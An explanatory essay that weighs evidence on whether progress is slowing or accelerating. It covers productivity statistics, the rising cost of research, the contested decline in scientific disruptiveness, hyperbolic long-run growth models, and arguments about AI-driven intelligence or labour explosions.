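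Gordon accepts that computing and communications kept improving after 1970. But he writes in Prospect's *The end of economic growth* that progress slowed in most of the other things people care about, including food, clothing, housing, transport and health. In 2012 he asked readers to choose between keeping running water and indoor toilets but using nothing invented after 2002, and having every new device but fetching their water from outside. He expected nearly everyone to choose the first option.

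His statistical evidence is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Daily Quiddity (2016) reposted an article on the book that gives his estimates for the United States:

| Period | Growth in total factor productivity, per cent a year |
|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89 |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57 |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03 |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40 |

After fifty years at the 1920–70 rate, the same labour and capital produce about two and a half times as much. At the average rate since 1970, about 0.64 per cent a year, they produce only 1.4 times as much. Gordon credits the brief recovery after 1994 to computers and the internet, and thinks most of the gains from them were over within a decade.

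In an article for the IMF (2016), he also predicts that an ageing population, public debt and a slower rise in education will hold back American growth. These would reduce growth even if innovation were faster than ever, so they are not evidence that it has slowed.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made a similar argument in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He thought the United States had grown fast by picking "low-hanging fruit": free land, a set of powerful inventions, and large numbers of bright children who had never been to a good school. By the 1970s most of it was gone, and the income of the typical family began to grow much more slowly. Cowen was less pessimistic than Gordon and expected new breakthroughs to end the stagnation eventually, so someone can accept his account of the past and still expect rapid change.

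### The rising cost of new ideas

Slow growth could also mean that people are putting less effort into research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by measuring research productivity, which they define as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculate that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so that rising pay is not counted as rising effort. If ideas were no harder to find than before, a constant number of researchers would produce a constant annual growth rate.

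Keeping computer chips improving at the pace of Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Kurzweil assumed in his model of accelerating returns that extra spending would raise the growth rate, but in chips the extra effort only kept the rate from falling.

Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in farming and medicine. Research on corn and soybean seeds rose more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009, but yield growth did not speed up. New drug approvals per researcher fell by a factor of about five between 1970 and 2014. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, so growth has fallen by almost half.

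The figure for the whole economy is the least reliable of these, because total factor productivity depends on much besides research. The figure would also be low if researchers were spreading out over more and more products while doing as well as ever on each. The study therefore looks at single products such as chips and corn, where that explanation does not apply.

Steady exponential progress can depend on steeply rising effort. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 40 per cent a year, making it 29 times better in ten years. Suppose also that each 29-fold improvement makes the next one harder to find, so that research productivity halves.

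| Year | Researchers needed to keep growth at 40 per cent | Growth if there are always 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 40 per cent |
| 10 | 2,000 | 23 per cent |
| 20 | 4,000 | 16 per cent |
| 30 | 8,000 | 12 per cent |
| 40 | 16,000 | 10 per cent |

In the first case, the technology improves at a steady exponential rate and is about 700,000 times better after forty years, so someone who looked only at its performance would see no sign of trouble. With a constant team, it would be less than a thousand times better. The example's numbers are close to those for chips, where research productivity has halved about every ten years.

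Bloom and colleagues calculate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. That is hard to sustain with human researchers alone. Researchers now make up about 1 per cent of American workers. If their number doubled every 13 years and the workforce stayed the same size, every worker would be a researcher in less than ninety years.

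Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and by 2014 large chips had several billion, so each researcher added far more transistors to a chip than before. By that measure, research became more productive. But accelerationists extend percentage trends, so the relevant figure for their forecasts is the number of people needed to keep a percentage trend going.

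### Counting innovations

Others have tried to count innovations directly. In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner took more than 7,000 events from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. By this measure innovation peaked in 1873 and has been declining since. He expected it to fall to the level of the Middle Ages by about 2024.

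Kurzweil objected that the list was arbitrary. He was right, although his own milestone chart has the same weakness. Historians may also not yet recognize the importance of recent events. Dividing by population is also misleading. The world had roughly four and a half times as many people in 2005 as in 1873, so Huebner's measure would have fallen by almost 80 per cent even if the number of innovations per year had stayed the same. Most people alive in either year had no chance to do research. Predicting how fast technology will change also requires the total number of innovations, which can rise while the number per person falls.

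### Disruptive papers and patents

In January 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published a study in *Nature* that seemed to give such counts a firmer basis. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Analysis of millions of papers and patents*, it covered more than 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million US patents from 1976 to 2010. The study used the CD index, which distinguishes work that consolidates a field from work that disrupts it. The reasoning is that if a paper makes earlier research obsolete, later authors will cite the paper without citing the sources it built on.

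Researchers calculate a paper's index by counting three groups of papers published in the five years after it. *F* is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and *R* is the number that cite its references but not the paper. The index is (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*), which runs from −1 for the most consolidating work to 1 for the most disruptive. Suppose ten later papers cite a paper, four of them also cite one of its references, and ten others cite only its references. Then *F* is 6, *B* is 4 and *R* is 10, so the index is 0.1.

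The average index fell by around 90 per cent over the period and ended near zero. The paper attributed part of the fall to scientists and inventors drawing on a narrower range of earlier work. Even on the original results, the number of highly disruptive papers stayed constant, and their share fell because the total number of papers grew (Science Media Centre Spain, 2023).

The most serious challenge came from Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*. They noticed that a paper with no recorded references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. If a database lost the reference list of the paper in the example above, all ten citing papers would count towards *F*, and the index would jump from 0.1 to 1. The original study's averages included about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of 1, but a fault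 in plotting software left them out of its charts of how scores were distributed. Excluding these papers and patents almost eliminated the decline for papers and substantially reduced it for patents.

Holst and colleagues then checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents listed as having no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have them. Because missing references are more common in older records, the team concluded that the fall in the index mostly reflected improvements in record-keeping.

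*The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023) found a further problem with the patent analysis: the original study ignored every citation to a patent from before 1976. One patent from 1980 cited 13 earlier ones, all published between 1958 and 1974, so the study treated it as having no predecessors. Patents from 2003 lost few citations or none. Restoring the old citations lowered the average disruption index for 1980 from 0.39 to 0.09 and removed 88 per cent of the decline between 1980 and 2010.

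Macher and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive patents more than doubled between 1980 and 2016. But the US patent office granted about five times as many patents in 2016 as in 1980, so the share of patents that were highly disruptive fell.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the decline remains even with their critics' own corrections. When they added Holst's adjustment for papers without references to their statistical model, the index for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They compared this to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). They also criticized the quality of the critics' main database. About a fifth of the entries they could match were not research, and the database contained 456 *For Dummies* guides and several *Curious George* books. Of the 100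 papers that Holst's team had checked by hand, 48 were also in the database used by the 2023 study, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there.

The reply makes a convincing case that some decline remains, but it is much smaller than the one that made headlines. In the original study, the unadjusted average fell from 0.36 to zero for the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 for the social sciences. The figures are not fully comparable, because the model also adjusts for changes in how scientists cite, which are themselves part of the dispute. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports that Alexander Petersen and colleagues expect the average score to fall simply because there is ever more work to cite. After adjusting for this, they found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

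Park's team now relies on the number of other studies that agree with it. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. All three researchers behind the 2023 paper helped write it, and the team found the studies chiefly by searching for work that cited four articles, two of which Funk had co-written. Many of the studies also use the same index and overlapping databases, so they are not 105 independent confirmations. The more useful studies don't use citations. One analysed the wording of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Results for AI are mixed. One study found that AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, and another found that AI patents have become less disruptive over two decades.

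*Nature* published the critique and the reply together on 12 August 2026. By then the critics had softened their title to say that faults in the data "can partially drive" the decline. Their university, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says almost the whole decline disappears after correction, but that this does not show science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, says the finding holds every time his team tests it. The critics have since posted another reply. Curry and Waltman (2026) do not take a side in *Disruption eruption*, and they blame much of the confusion on the original database, which its owner does not allow researchers to share.

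Even a real decline would not necessarily mean slower progress. Most of the engineers who kept Moore's law going improved on existing methods, which the index counts as consolidation. The decline might also reflect an aging workforce rather than a smaller supply of big ideas. Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative* describes a study of 12.5 million scientists that found they become less likely to produce disruptive work as they age.

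### Progress that GDP misses

Accelerationists often reply that the productivity figures miss much of what technology provides. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what people pay for, so a free search engine, map or encyclopedia adds little to it. When Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked Americans in 2017 how much they would want to be paid to give up search engines for a year, the median answer was about $17,500.

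That is a large benefit, but to judge a slowdown we need to compare it with the benefits that GDP missed in earlier periods. People would also want a great deal of money to give up running water or antibiotics, and GDP never recorded most of those benefits either. In 1996 the economist William Nordhaus showed that conventional price data had missed most of the enormous fall in the cost of lighting since 1800. So Gordon's figures for the decades before 1970 also leave out a lot of progress.

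Mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if the statistics have become worse. Growth in total factor productivity was 1.49 percentage points lower in 2004–14 than in 1920–70. To close that gap, statisticians would have had to miss an additional 1.49 per cent of output every year, or about 16 per cent of GDP by 2014. In 2017, Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago similarly calculated that close to $3 trillion of output a year would have to be missing to explain the slowdown after 2004. The largest estimate he could find of the internet's unrecorded benefits was only about a third of that. Mismeasurement of GDP also doesn't explain the results for chips and corn, which are based on counts of transistors and bushels.

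### Slow decades before surges

A second reply is that slow periods have ended before. In 1938 the economist Alvin Hansen warned of lasting stagnation in the United States, shortly before some of its fastest growth. Gordon answers in VoxEU's *Distinguishing between secular stagnation and slow long-term growth* that the country was lucky several times. War in Europe doubled its export orders in the winter of 1939–40, and government spending had doubled as a share of GDP before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

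Electricity explains the productivity surge of the 1920s better than war does. In 1900 electric motors drove less than 5 per cent of the machinery in American factories. Owners who bought a motor often used it to turn the same shafts and belts their steam engine had turned. The large gains came some forty years after Edison's light bulb, when owners put a motor on each machine and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Low productivity growth in the 2010s is therefore weak evidence that that decade's inventions were unimportant.

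This reply succeeds only if some current technology is at the stage electricity had reached in 1900, and AI is the obvious candidate. A surge like those of the past would disprove Gordon's forecast, but it would still fall far short of the 20 or 30 per cent growth that many accelerationists predict. Output per hour grew by 2.82 per cent a year between 1920 and 1970, the best half-century in Gordon's account. Computers and the internet together raised growth in total factor productivity to only about 1 per cent, and for only ten years.

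### If AI systems did the research

The third reply starts from the premise that ideas are getting harder to find. In Bloom's equation, growth equals research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers. Population and education limit the number of human researchers, but a company with enough computers can run as many copies of an AI system as it likes. If those copies could do research, the number of researchers could grow much faster than research productivity falls.

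A one-time increase in research effort from AI would not keep growth high. At the rate American research effort has had to grow to keep the economy growing steadily, a tenfold increase would cover about 43 years. Growth would jump at first, then slow as the new researchers used up the easier ideas. To keep growth high, the number or ability of AI researchers would have to keep rising faster than research productivity falls. Whether AI can improve its own software quickly enough for that is a separate question about returns to research.

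The AI systems would also have to do all the work that research involves. Bloom's measure of effective researchers includes the laboratories, field plots and clinical trials that research money pays for. A thousand copies of a program might suggest a thousand promising cancer drugs in an afternoon, but doctors would still need years to find out whether the drugs helped patients live longer.

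## Does the long history of economic growth point to an explosion?

The productivity slowdown covers about fifty years. Economic growth has sped up enormously over thousands of years, and some researchers think this longer record is the better guide to the future.

### Doomsday on a Friday

In November 1960, three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois published a forecast of world population in *Science*. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of how many people had been alive at various dates since the time of Christ. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Their equation is

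*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. Whenever the time left halves, the population doubles. The curve typically missed the historical estimates by about 7 per cent, and the authors gave the date a margin of error of five and a half years.

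The table compares the equation's value at the start of each year with the actual population, rounded from United Nations figures.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For some thirty years after the forecast, the world had more people than the equation predicted. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (listed in his *Papers on World Population*). But by then population was already growing more slowly than the equation required. The required growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which was 1.7 per cent in 1968 and 2.1 per cent in 1980. The actual rate peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968, according to the economist David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), and averaged 1.8 per cent in the 1980s. Population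 stayed above the curve only because it was already above it when growth fell below the required rate. At the start of 2025 the equation required growth of 53 per cent a year, and the actual rate was below 1 per cent.

Von Foerster and his colleagues were half joking, as their choice of date suggests. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran it backwards and found that a lone "Adam" would have lived 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not really believe the forecast and was using it to argue for birth control. He thought technology would keep feeding a growing population, so people's great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. He and his colleagues wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism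 to hold the average family to just over two children. Families have since shrunk to about that size, in most countries without compulsion. The United Nations puts the world average at about 2.2 births per woman, down from nearly five in 1960.

### More people, more ideas

Animal populations usually grow more slowly as they become crowded. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate, so a larger population can cooperate better against nature. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) turned this into an economic model by adding the older idea that a larger population has more inventors. An invention costs the same to make whether a hundred people use it or a hundred million, so each additional inventor can benefit everyone.

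The simplest version of Kremer's model has three parts:

1. **Output.** Total output is *A* × *p*^*α*, where *A* is the level of technology and *p* is the population. The exponent *α* is less than 1 because the amount of land never changes, so each extra worker adds less than the last.
2. **Population.** As Thomas Malthus argued, population rises when income per person is above subsistence and falls when it is below. Income therefore keeps returning to subsistence, and better technology leads to more people instead of richer ones. If *α* is two-thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people.
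3. **Ideas.** Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so technology grows at the rate *g* × *p*, where *g* is research productivity per person.

Together these give a population growth rate of *g* × *p* / (1 − *α*). A population twice as large has twice the growth rate, so growth is hyperbolic.

Kremer compared this with estimates of world population going back a million years. These estimates suggest that the population grew by less than 0.001 per cent a year before 10,000 BC, about 0.04 per cent from then until AD 1, about 0.07 per cent until 1600, and 2 per cent in the 1960s. In his main regression, each additional billion people raised the growth rate by about half a percentage point. By that rule, today's population of 8.2 billion should be growing by more than 4 per cent a year.

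Because countries copy one another's inventions, the model does not imply that populous countries get rich faster. Kremer therefore looked for regions that could not copy one another. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas from melting ice cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have been technologically ahead when Europeans renewed contact around 1500.

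| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Density predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set *g*) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | not given |

The level of technology followed the same order as land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars. Australia had boomerangs and polished stone tools, and Tasmania had neither. The Tasmanians had also lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that the four inhabited regions had a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order at random.

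Those odds hold only if size was the only relevant difference between the regions. But larger landmasses also tend to have more domesticable plants and animals, which would produce the same order even if population had no effect on invention. The model also predicts less than a sixth of the density that the Americas had. The comparison is decent evidence that isolation in small groups holds technology back, but much weaker evidence for Kremer's formula.

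### When richer people had fewer children

The loop broke down because extra output stopped producing extra people. In the fuller version of his model, Kremer assumes that population growth rises with income in poor societies and falls with it in rich ones. His reasons include that parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time raising children, and that parents with more education have fewer children. In the model, technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so incomes rise, and then birth rates fall.

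People began using additional output to live better instead of raising more children. This had started in some rich countries by the nineteenth century, and it slowed world population growth from the late 1960s. *End of the world in 2026?* replots von Foerster's curve against recent data and attributes the curve's failure to its having no limit on resources. Kremer's explanation fits better, since families shrank early in countries where food was plentiful.

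But Kremer was explaining a change that had already happened. Von Foerster could not have foreseen it from data before 1960, because the world as a whole had never been rich enough for the effect to show.

### Hanson's growth modes

Once population stopped tracking technology, researchers turned to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano lists how long each doubling has taken since AD 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975, and the next took 20 years.

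The economist Robin Hanson thinks this history consists of a few long periods of ordinary exponential growth, separated by jumps. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, gives these doubling times in the version he prefers:

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC |
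| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

Each growth mode was roughly 150 to 250 times faster than the one before. If another jump of that size followed, the economy would double every one to two weeks. But Hanson also tried adding four exponentials together, which fitted the data almost as well. In that version, the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he expects the economy to be doubling every month or faster within a century or so.

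Hanson's preferred version also implies that the world economy should have been doubling about every twelve and a half years around 2020, because the growth rate should be halfway between those of farming and industry when industry overtakes farming. The economy actually took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. The next jump also did not come when the earlier modes would suggest. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, a faster mode would have replaced it in 1976 or 1996.

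### Roodman's median date of 2047

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built a model that includes chance, because a smooth curve can't account for events like plagues or lucky inventions. Roughly, the growth rate of world output *y* is *s* × *y*^*B*, plus a constant, plus a random shock at every moment. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential on average, and if *B* is above zero, it tends to accelerate. Roodman fitted the model to estimates of output since 10,000 BC and found a *B* of 0.55, so the *s* × *y*^*B* term rises by nearly half each time output doubles.

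Roodman then simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one, output exploded by 3000 BC, and in others it had still not done so by AD 5000. When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. The chance that it never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. He had hoped that adding randomness would make infinity avoidable, but it did not.

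He checked the model by fitting it to the data up to each date and comparing the next figure with the fitted model's simulations. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 per cent of the simulations, so the model underestimated the industrial revolution. The four most recent figures, all since 1990, were low compared with the simulations. The smooth version of his curve, which reaches infinity in 2047, implies growth of more than 6 per cent a year in 2019 and about 8.5 per cent in 2026, while the world economy has been growing at about 3 per cent.

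Roodman does not think output will become infinite. He argues that steady growth is harder to explain than explosive growth, because standard economic models produce steady growth only when economists assume it from the start. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, even though its population growth fell from 2.9 per cent to 0.7 per cent. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest. Output could rise enormously, most likely because of AI, or it could collapse if growth destroys natural resources the economy needs.

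Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, finds steady growth less puzzling. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he argues that new ideas get harder to find, so the number of researchers must keep rising just to hold growth steady. On this account, growth has not accelerated since 1880 because nothing was making the number of researchers rise ever faster.

### Guesswork about the ancient world

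Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BC, so figures for such early dates are estimates. Kremer and many others use those of the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Published estimates for AD 1 range from about 170 million to 400 million. Kremer uses 170 million, and in his figures population grows by more than half over the next thousand years. If the population in AD 1 was actually 300 million and his figure for AD 1000 is right, population fell slightly.

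Researchers derived the figures for ancient output from population, so the figures are not independent evidence. Roodman's series starts with 4 million people who each produce $400 a year, an estimate of bare subsistence. For the two million years of hunting before 10,000 BC, Hanson has only two population estimates, so it is not surprising that an exponential fits them. Brad DeLong, who assembled the output series Hanson used, warns in a paper quoted by Equitable Growth that agreement among such estimates does not make them correct.

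In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) argues that the ancient data are too poor to show that growth accelerated smoothly. He thinks a few separate jumps, chiefly farming and industry, explain the record at least as well. In Hanson's comparison, a model of separate jumps had an average error of under 2 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola. But the jump model had about eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola only three, so the jump model was bound to fit more closely. In a comment under Garfinkel's essay, Roodman conceded that with data this bad, advanced mathematics may reveal no more than ordinary argument would.

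What to expect next depends on whether growth has followed a curve or come in jumps. If growth naturally accelerates with size, the slow decades since 1975 are a pause and the trend should resume. If farming and industry each had their own causes, growth could stay near 3 per cent until something comparable happens, and the dates of the earlier jumps would be little help in predicting when. Growth must have accelerated at some point, even if the historical data are bad. If the population had grown by even 0.1 per cent a year since 10,000 BC, the 4 million people alive then would have about 650 billion descendants now.

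### Machines in place of children

The population loop broke because richer people chose to have fewer children. AI could restore it if machines can do people's work, because companies can buy more machines when they want them. Higher output would then pay for more AI systems, some of which would do research, and their discoveries would raise output again. AI Impacts notes that the world economy could not keep doubling much faster than every 10 to 20 years without a radical change in birth rates, but that this limit might disappear if machines can replace human labour.

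The loop could accelerate even though ideas are getting harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, imagine an economy in which capital, including AI systems, does all the work. If doubling the capital multiplies output by 2^*β* while technology stays the same, growth becomes hyperbolic when *β* plus the returns to research is greater than 1. Using work by Bloom and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu put the returns to research for the US economy at 0.32, which means that doubling the research input makes the economy about 25 per cent more productive. So *β* only has to exceed 0.68, and it would be 1 if twice as many machines could produce twice as much.

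This is a stronger argument than extending a curve, because it gives a reason for growth to speed up again, but it assumes a lot about what AI can automate. If some essential work still requires people, or land that nobody can make more of, doubling the machines will not double everything that production needs. Ancient population figures are not evidence about whether AI can automate enough of research and ordinary work.

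### Nordhaus's tests

If computers were already starting to replace other inputs on a large scale, economic statistics should show it. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, modelled this process and devised tests for it. In the model, businesses can substitute computers and software for other inputs fairly easily. As computing gets better, they use more of it, so the fast-improving part of the economy makes up a growing share of the whole. Growth speeds up even if computing improves at a constant rate, and capital owners' share of income approaches 100 per cent.

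Most of the tests failed. Productivity growth, for example, should have been rising but was falling. Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* counts four failures out of six in the working paper. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* counts five out of seven, with the other two putting the event more than a century away.

These results are good evidence against a singularity that was already building gradually in the 2010s. They are weaker evidence about AI systems built since, because the data came from an economy in which computers did little of the thinking that people are paid to do. A technology that replaced almost no workers until it became good enough to replace many would have failed the same tests shortly before that point.

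### After the pattern failed

Researchers who fitted hyperbolas to the long record found that the curves reach infinity on different dates: 2026 for von Foerster, 2004 for the best hyperbola in Hanson's paper and 2047 for Roodman's median. The date varies too much with the data and the method to be worth planning around. Even if AI did restore the loop, the date would not become reliable, because the speed of the old curve depended on how quickly people had children and how often they invented things. A new curve's speed would depend on how quickly companies could build chips and power stations and how good the AI systems were at research.

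The historical record counts against treating growth of 2 or 3 per cent a year as a law of nature. A careful observer in 1700 who projected past growth forward would have expected the economy to take centuries to double, and would have been badly wrong. So it is a mistake to call growth of 20 or 30 per cent impossible just because it has never happened. But the move from farming to industrial growth rates took more than a century, so it offers no precedent for a jump of that size within ten years.

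Von Foerster's equation fitted two thousand years of data and had a reasonable mechanism, but it failed because it assumed that people would keep having larger families as they grew richer, even once the world was richer than ever. The AI version of the argument likewise assumes that companies will be able to turn money into workers that can replace people in nearly every job, which no economy has yet done.

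## Could AI that improves AI set off runaway progress?

Companies might automate AI research well before most other work, because it takes place almost entirely on computers and the people who would have to automate it already know the job. If AI systems did the research, better systems would do it faster, and progress might become self-reinforcing. Progress might also slow down if the remaining ideas get harder to find faster than the systems improve, or stall if it depends on work that extra intelligence cannot speed up.

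### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes Good's 1965 conclusion that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. That conclusion does not follow, even if every machine can design a better one. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, the second improves on that by 5 per cent, the third by 2.5 per cent, and so on. Each machine is better than the last, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Good also left out how long each redesign would take.

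In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version:

1. People will build AI as intelligent as a human being before long.
2. If they do, AI more intelligent than any human being will follow soon after.
3. If that exists, superintelligence will follow soon after. By this he means AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.
4. So superintelligence will exist before too long.

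Each premise assumes that no disaster, decision to stop, or other obstacle gets in the way. Chalmers let "before long" mean within centuries and "soon after" mean within decades, so someone could accept his whole argument and still reject the dates Clark and Altman give.

The third premise fills Good's gap. Chalmers defends it by claiming that a rise in intelligence brings at least a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can always design another that is 10 per cent more intelligent again, the fiftieth machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designer. As evidence, he compares Alan Turing with an average person who invented nothing of importance. He suggests that the difference in ability between them was fairly small, yet Turing helped to invent the computer.

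### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the hypothesis relies on growth assumptions its defenders have not supported. The Turing example, for instance, shows at most that small differences in ability matter a lot near the human level, which is little evidence about machines a hundred times more intelligent.

Thorstad points out that research usually meets diminishing returns, as it has in computer chips and crops. He adds that one slow step can hold up a whole process and that computing has physical limits. He also disputes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that "recalcitrance", Bostrom's word for how strongly a system resists improvement, would fall as systems became more powerful. Bostrom cited the doubling of hardware and software performance every 18 months. According to a forum *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad replies that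 fifty years of better hardware have brought diminishing gains in intelligence, so recalcitrance has probably been rising.

This reply depends on how one measures intelligence. A chess program gains a roughly constant number of rating points each time its computer doubles in speed, which looks like a poor return. But each gain also multiplies the program's odds of beating a given opponent by a roughly constant factor, so the same progress can look steady when measured in rating points and exponential when measured in odds.

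Ord describes how many recent models get around the problem. Suppose an AI system is exactly as good at research as a person and never gets any cleverer. If it finds a way to run on half the computing power, the same computers can run twice as many copies, and those copies can look for the next saving. Ord calls this a labour explosion instead of an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

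The objection about hardware doesn't apply to a labour explosion, but the one about diminishing returns does. The copies multiply while ideas get harder to find, and whether progress runs away depends on which happens faster. Chalmers and Bostrom had no measurements of these rates, so Thorstad's complaint was fair. Economists have since tried to measure them.

### The returns to research

The key quantity is the returns to research, *r*, which is how many times performance doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research. If *r* is 1.2, doubling the input makes the software more than twice as efficient, so the AI workforce more than doubles and the next round goes faster. If *r* is 0.7, the workforce less than doubles, which is too little to offset the growing difficulty of the research, so each round takes longer.

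The standard equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

where *A* is the efficiency of the software, *E* is the amount of research labour and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra researchers help, and it is below 1 if they get in one another's way. The difficulty exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, *E* is proportional to *A*, so the percentage growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). Growth speeds up if *λ* is greater than *β*. The returns to research are *r* = *λ*/*β*, and each doubling takes 2^(*β*(1−*r*)) times as long as the one before.

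If the first doubling takes 12 months and the difficulty exponent is 1, each later doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before it when *r* = 1.2, and 1.23 times as long when *r* = 0.7. The table gives the total months elapsed.

| Doublings | Improvement | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 32 times | 95 | 60 | 46 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 363 | 120 | 70 |
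| 20 | about 1 million times | 3,271 | 240 | 87 |
| No end | infinite | never | never | 93 |

When *r* is 1.2, the intervals never add up to more than about 93 months, however many doublings there are, so growth is hyperbolic. The total also depends on the difficulty exponent, *β*. If *β* were 0.5 and *r* still 1.2, the total would be 179 months.

These figures assume that AI does all the research, that *r* never changes, and that nothing except research labour limits progress. None of this is true today, and *r* cannot stay above 1 for ever, because software will eventually approach the limits of what a computer can do.

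Even with *r* below 1, automation could greatly speed up progress for a while. A company that replaced a few thousand researchers with millions of AI systems would get a sudden jump in research effort. Suppose that jump cut the time it takes software efficiency to double from 12 months to 3. With *r* = 0.7, each later doubling would take longer, but seven would pass before one took as long as 12 months. The software would become 128 times more efficient in about three and a half years instead of seven.

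Ord points out that the infinite result depends on treating progress as continuous. In practice, AI systems come in generations, and each one takes time to design and train. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined digital researchers who doubled their own speed in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and reached infinite speed after four years. They reach it only because the time per generation shrinks towards zero. If each generation takes some minimum time, however short, only a finite number fit into any finite period, and each makes only a finite improvement.

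Growth can still be faster than exponential under this limit. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first is twice as good as its predecessor, the second four times as good, the third eight times, and so on. After two years the systems would be about 69 billion times better, without a mathematical singularity. Ord thinks growth of this kind, faster than exponential but never infinite, is the default if improvements keep compounding.

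### Estimates of r

Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that researchers usually estimate *r* by comparing how fast algorithms have improved in the past with how fast research inputs have grown. If efficiency triples each year while research input doubles, *r* is about 1.6. If both triple, *r* is 1.

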